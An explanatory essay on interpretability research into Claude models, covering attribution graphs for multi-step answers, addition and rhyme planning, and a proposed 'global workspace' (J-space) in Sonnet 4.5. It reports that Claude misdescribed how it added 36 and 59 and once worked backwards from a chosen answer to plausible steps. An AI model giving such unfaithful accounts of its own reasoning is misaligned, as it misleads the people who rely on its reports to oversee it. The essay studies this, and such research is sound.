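Two people can share the concept of a number and still add in different ways. To find out whether a model adds as a person does, researchers need to trace one calculation through the model's layers. They can then ask the model how it got the answer and compare its explanation with what they found.

### Tracing one answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A person would probably think of Texas first. The model might also identify Texas first, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps behind this and other short answers.

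They first trained a more readable substitute for part of the model. They kept attention, the component of each layer that moves information between tokens, and replaced the component that does further arithmetic with a network of 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They ran the sentence through this substitute and calculated how much each active feature raised or lowered the others and the final answer. This gave them a graph of features joined by arrows, which they simplified by dropping the weak connections and manually grouping features with similar meanings.

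In the graph for the Dallas question, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The model used a shortcut alongside these two steps. Because the graph describes the substitute, the researchers tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named the capitals of other states. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento".

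The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. Even a good graph captures only a small fraction of what the model did. The substitute doesn't reproduce Claude's activations exactly, and nobody can interpret the leftover differences. It also copies Claude's attention without explaining it. When the model had to give the opposite of "small" in French, one important step seemed to work by changing which tokens the model attended to, and this didn't appear in the graph. A step that appears in a graph and is confirmed by an intervention probably happened, but a step missing from the graph may have happened too.

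### Adding 36 and 59

Claude computed 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer by combining something near 36 with something near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other found only the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activated a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

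Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they can, even when the rough estimate is slightly off. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so if the model picked the one nearest its estimate, an error of up to 4 would still lead to the right answer.

To work out what each feature did, the researchers recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. On a grid of these sums, with one number along each side, a feature for sums near 92 should appear as a diagonal band, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 should appear as regularly spaced dots.

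The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One passage cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960. The journal published one volume a year, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature helped Claude predict that year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead. The model therefore uses the same remembered fact in very different settings, as people do.

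With the column method, you can't finish the tens until you have added 6 and 9 to see whether to carry. Claude doesn't need to carry, because its rough path works with both numbers in full. Both methods use the sum of 6 and 9, which Claude has memorised, as most adults have.

People also have a rough sense of quantity. In 1991, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleague Laurent Cohen described a man with brain damage who had lost exact arithmetic but kept his sense of size. He could no longer tell that 2 + 2 = 5 was wrong, but he still rejected 2 + 2 = 9. Claude's two paths have a similar split between exact arithmetic and rough size. However, a person's sense of size is usually too coarse to choose between 85 and 95, though it can rule out 950. To get the tens digit, most people need an exact method, such as carrying, or adding 60 and taking away 1.

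The two procedures should also go wrong in different ways. Forgetting to carry gives 85, a mistake that is possible only when there is something to carry. A bad estimate in Claude's rough path could give either 85 or 105, and could also spoil a sum like 31 + 44, which has no carry. Researchers could therefore test the traced account by collecting enough wrong answers, without looking inside the model.

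### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Because pre-training scores a model on one token at a time, you might expect it to start a line of verse with no ending planned, as the researchers did.

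When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude changed the words leading up to the rhyme so that the line could end with "habit". They also planted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with the planted word 70 per cent of the time. For example, Claude continued a poem about moonlight with "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, planting "green" at any other token had no effect.

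The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Their method may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

Training can reward planning even though planning is not an explicit objective. The model uses its activations at the line break to predict later tokens in the line, so it will predict the end of the line better if it has already worked out "rabbit" at the break. The small networks that Shai and colleagues trained likewise kept information that they needed only for later symbols. People often rhyme by choosing the last word first and writing towards it, so Claude resembles them here in the order of its steps as well as in the result.

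### Explaining an answer

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced that conversation too and found the same features, so Claude had not switched to the column method. It described a correct way to do the sum, but not the one the researchers found in its layers.

The researchers' explanation is that a model learns to add and to explain addition separately. It learns to explain addition from training text that describes how people add. It learns to add by whatever computation improves its predictions, and nothing in training requires that computation to match the explanation.

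People also misreport why they did something, as Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in a 1977 paper. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but none mentioned its position when asked for a reason. In later experiments on choice blindness, people looked at photographs of two faces and chose the more attractive one, and the experimenters then handed them the photograph they had rejected. Many didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

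Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this position fall back on common beliefs about why anyone would make such a choice. Claude's account of its addition looks similar, since it gave the usual explanation for a sum of that kind. But someone who has carried a 1 can normally tell you so. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that people do have genuine introspection, mostly for slow computations that they carry out one step at a time. Column addition is one of these for a person, but Claude's production of 95 was more like an adult recalling that 6 + 9 is 15, which she can do without knowing how.

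The written steps of a longer answer can mislead in the same way. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's post about this research, describes a maths problem in which Claude decided what number the calculation should end with and then found steps that led there. It had written the rhyming couplet in much the same order, which is a good way to write a poem, but anyone reading the calculation would take the steps as the reason for the answer. A pupil who has seen the answer to 47 × 36 in the back of the book can also work towards it, and every line of her working may be correct. We can't tell from one case how common this problem is.

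### Concepts that a model can report

Some of what happens in your brain is easier to report than the rest. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that you can't describe how you are controlling your breathing, but you can describe a plan to go shopping. You can also keep the plan in mind and use it to make other decisions.

Global workspace theory explains the difference by proposing that the brain has many specialised processes that work largely on their own, and that a small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to all of them, including those that produce speech. Bernard Baars proposed the theory, and Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed it into a theory about neurons. Its supporters offer it as a theory of consciousness, but researchers can test what it implies about report and reasoning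 without settling whether it explains consciousness.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They began with report, and searched each layer for directions that tend to make the model produce a particular word, either immediately or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, uses two formulas:

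J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

scores = W · norm(Jh)

Here *h* is the activation at one layer and token, and h_final is the activation in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in *h* alters h_final, and the researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts. The function norm rescales the result, and W is the model's own matrix for turning its last-layer activations into a score for each token.

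The averaging matters because a direction may promote a word in only one text. If a small push in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 3, 2 and 1 in three different texts, the average is 2, and the lens counts it as a direction for "spider". If a push in another direction raises the score by 6 in one text and lowers it by 3 in the other two, the average is zero, and that direction does not count. J-space is the researchers' name for the part of the model's activations that can be built from a small number of these word directions.

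The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". To test whether the J-space was special, they also found directions for concepts by another method and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside held only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, yet swapping it put the new concept among the model's five likeliest answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the part outside did so in 5 per cent.

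Another experiment adapted a test from earlier research on introspection. The researchers told the model that they might have planted a thought in its activations, asked what it noticed, and began its answer for it with a claim to have detected a thought. When they had planted nothing, the most likely next word was "elephant". When they planted "lightning", the model named lightning, and only at the point in its answer where it had to identify the thought. It named the planted concept in most trials. Because the researchers supplied the claim of detection, these results don't show that the model can tell whether a concept has been planted, and the "elephant" result suggests that it would have named something anyway.

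### Reasoning without writing

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Sonnet 4.5 uses the J-space to work out answers or only to prepare words for output. They gave it questions with an unstated middle step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider", which appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the middle step produced the answer that matched the new step 70 per cent of the time.

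Swapping the animal took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model identified the spider before it worked out the number of legs. If swapping the animals changed the answer only because the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 using the same subtotals most people would. The lens showed 21 first, then 42 in later layers, and 49 close to the end, and interventions confirmed that these values mattered at those depths. The model could have worked out 8 + 34 + 7 instead, which gives the same answer without producing 21 or 42. The lens doesn't show how the model got 21 from 4 and 17. It may have used two paths, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did for 36 + 59.

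The researchers also tested whether different processes could use the same concept. They swapped "France" for "China" in questions about a country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. The swaps worked less consistently across a wider set of countries, months, animals and number words, succeeding in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double the strength.

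Not everything the model does depends on the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, it identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

The same was true of the count that Claude keeps to break lines in the right place. No count appeared in the J-space when Claude was simply continuing the text. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers appeared there, and changing them changed Claude's answer but not where it broke its lines. Similarly, a touch typist's fingers can find a key that she has trouble locating on a blank keyboard diagram.

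To test what the J-space contributes overall, the researchers removed its most active directions at every token. Sonnet 4.5 could still write fluently, judge whether a review was positive and answer multiple-choice questions, but it did much worse at analogies, summaries and questions with an unstated middle step. On mathematical word problems, it did far better when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. Written steps can therefore hold results that the model would otherwise have to keep in its activations, though in other cases a model may write them to fit an answer it has already chosen.

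### How close this is to the brain's workspace

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space with the theory's account of the brain. The J-space resembles that account more in what it does than in how it is built.

| Property of the brain's workspace | Evidence in the models |
|---|---|
| The person can report its contents | Strong, though the researchers chose the directions for this property |
| Many processes can use the same contents | Good. The next layer amplifies these directions up to about ten times as much as random ones |
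| It holds little at once | Partial. About 25 word directions are active at a time, many of them closely related |
| Contents enter all at once or not at all | Partial. The model settles on one reading of an ambiguous input |
| It connects separate specialised processes | Not shown |
| Loops of activity keep its contents going | Absent while the model processes a single token |

Ignition is the theory's term for sudden entry into the workspace. In people, a faint image either triggers widespread brain activity about a quarter of a second later or fades unnoticed. To look for a counterpart in a language model, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input for two country names in varying proportions, in sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit ...". In early layers, the activations varied with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the model, they were close to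 those for one country or the other, with a sharp switch between them. Dehaene and Naccache had asked for this kind of evidence, but they still write that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated", because in the brain it also depends on competition for limited space.

The evidence for that competition is modest. The model could hold two concepts while copying a sentence, but it had trouble holding a concept while doing multi-step arithmetic. When it read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in a single layer. People can usually hold three or four things in working memory. The model has less need to hold things because it can look back at every earlier token.

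Dehaene and Naccache also proposed tests that psychologists use on people. One measures whether a person can connect two things separated by a delay, which they believe requires the workspace. In a version for Claude, a list that began with "violin" always ended with "river". In preliminary results, removing J-space content made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent.

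In another test, people have to resist an automatic response. The researchers described a holiday with croissants and the Louvre to the model, and told it either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier J-space layers barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to fail when told to name a different country. This resembles human control more closely than a similar score would, because the interference mainly damaged the harder task.

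### Objections to the workspace

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues accept that some of the model's representations are available for both report and reasoning. They are less sure that these form a single connected system. The model might use separate mechanisms to make some concepts available for arithmetic and others for creative writing, and the lens would find both kinds because both can lead to words.

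They also point out that the lens selects directions for their influence on later output, so those directions' wide effects inside the model are less surprising. This weakens the evidence for broadcasting, but it doesn't explain why the model continued in Spanish when the researchers had changed its answer to French. The estimates of capacity are uncertain too, since the lens can identify only concepts with one-token names. A concept like "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and others may not show up at all.

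Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge the problem with names and don't yet know what causes a concept to enter the J-space. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's models, although Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has replicated some of the findings on a model that anyone can download. *J-Space*, an independent explainer, also reproduces a small example on an open model.

The J-space might explain why Claude misdescribed its addition. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a model, like a person, may be unable to report processes outside its workspace, though they say the evidence for this is still thin. In the tests that swapped one concept for another, number words gave some of the poorest results, so models may do simple arithmetic largely outside the J-space. Or the lens, which detects words, may miss the form in which models represent small numbers. Gurnee and colleagues did not study the J-space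 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that gave the false account of carrying the 1.
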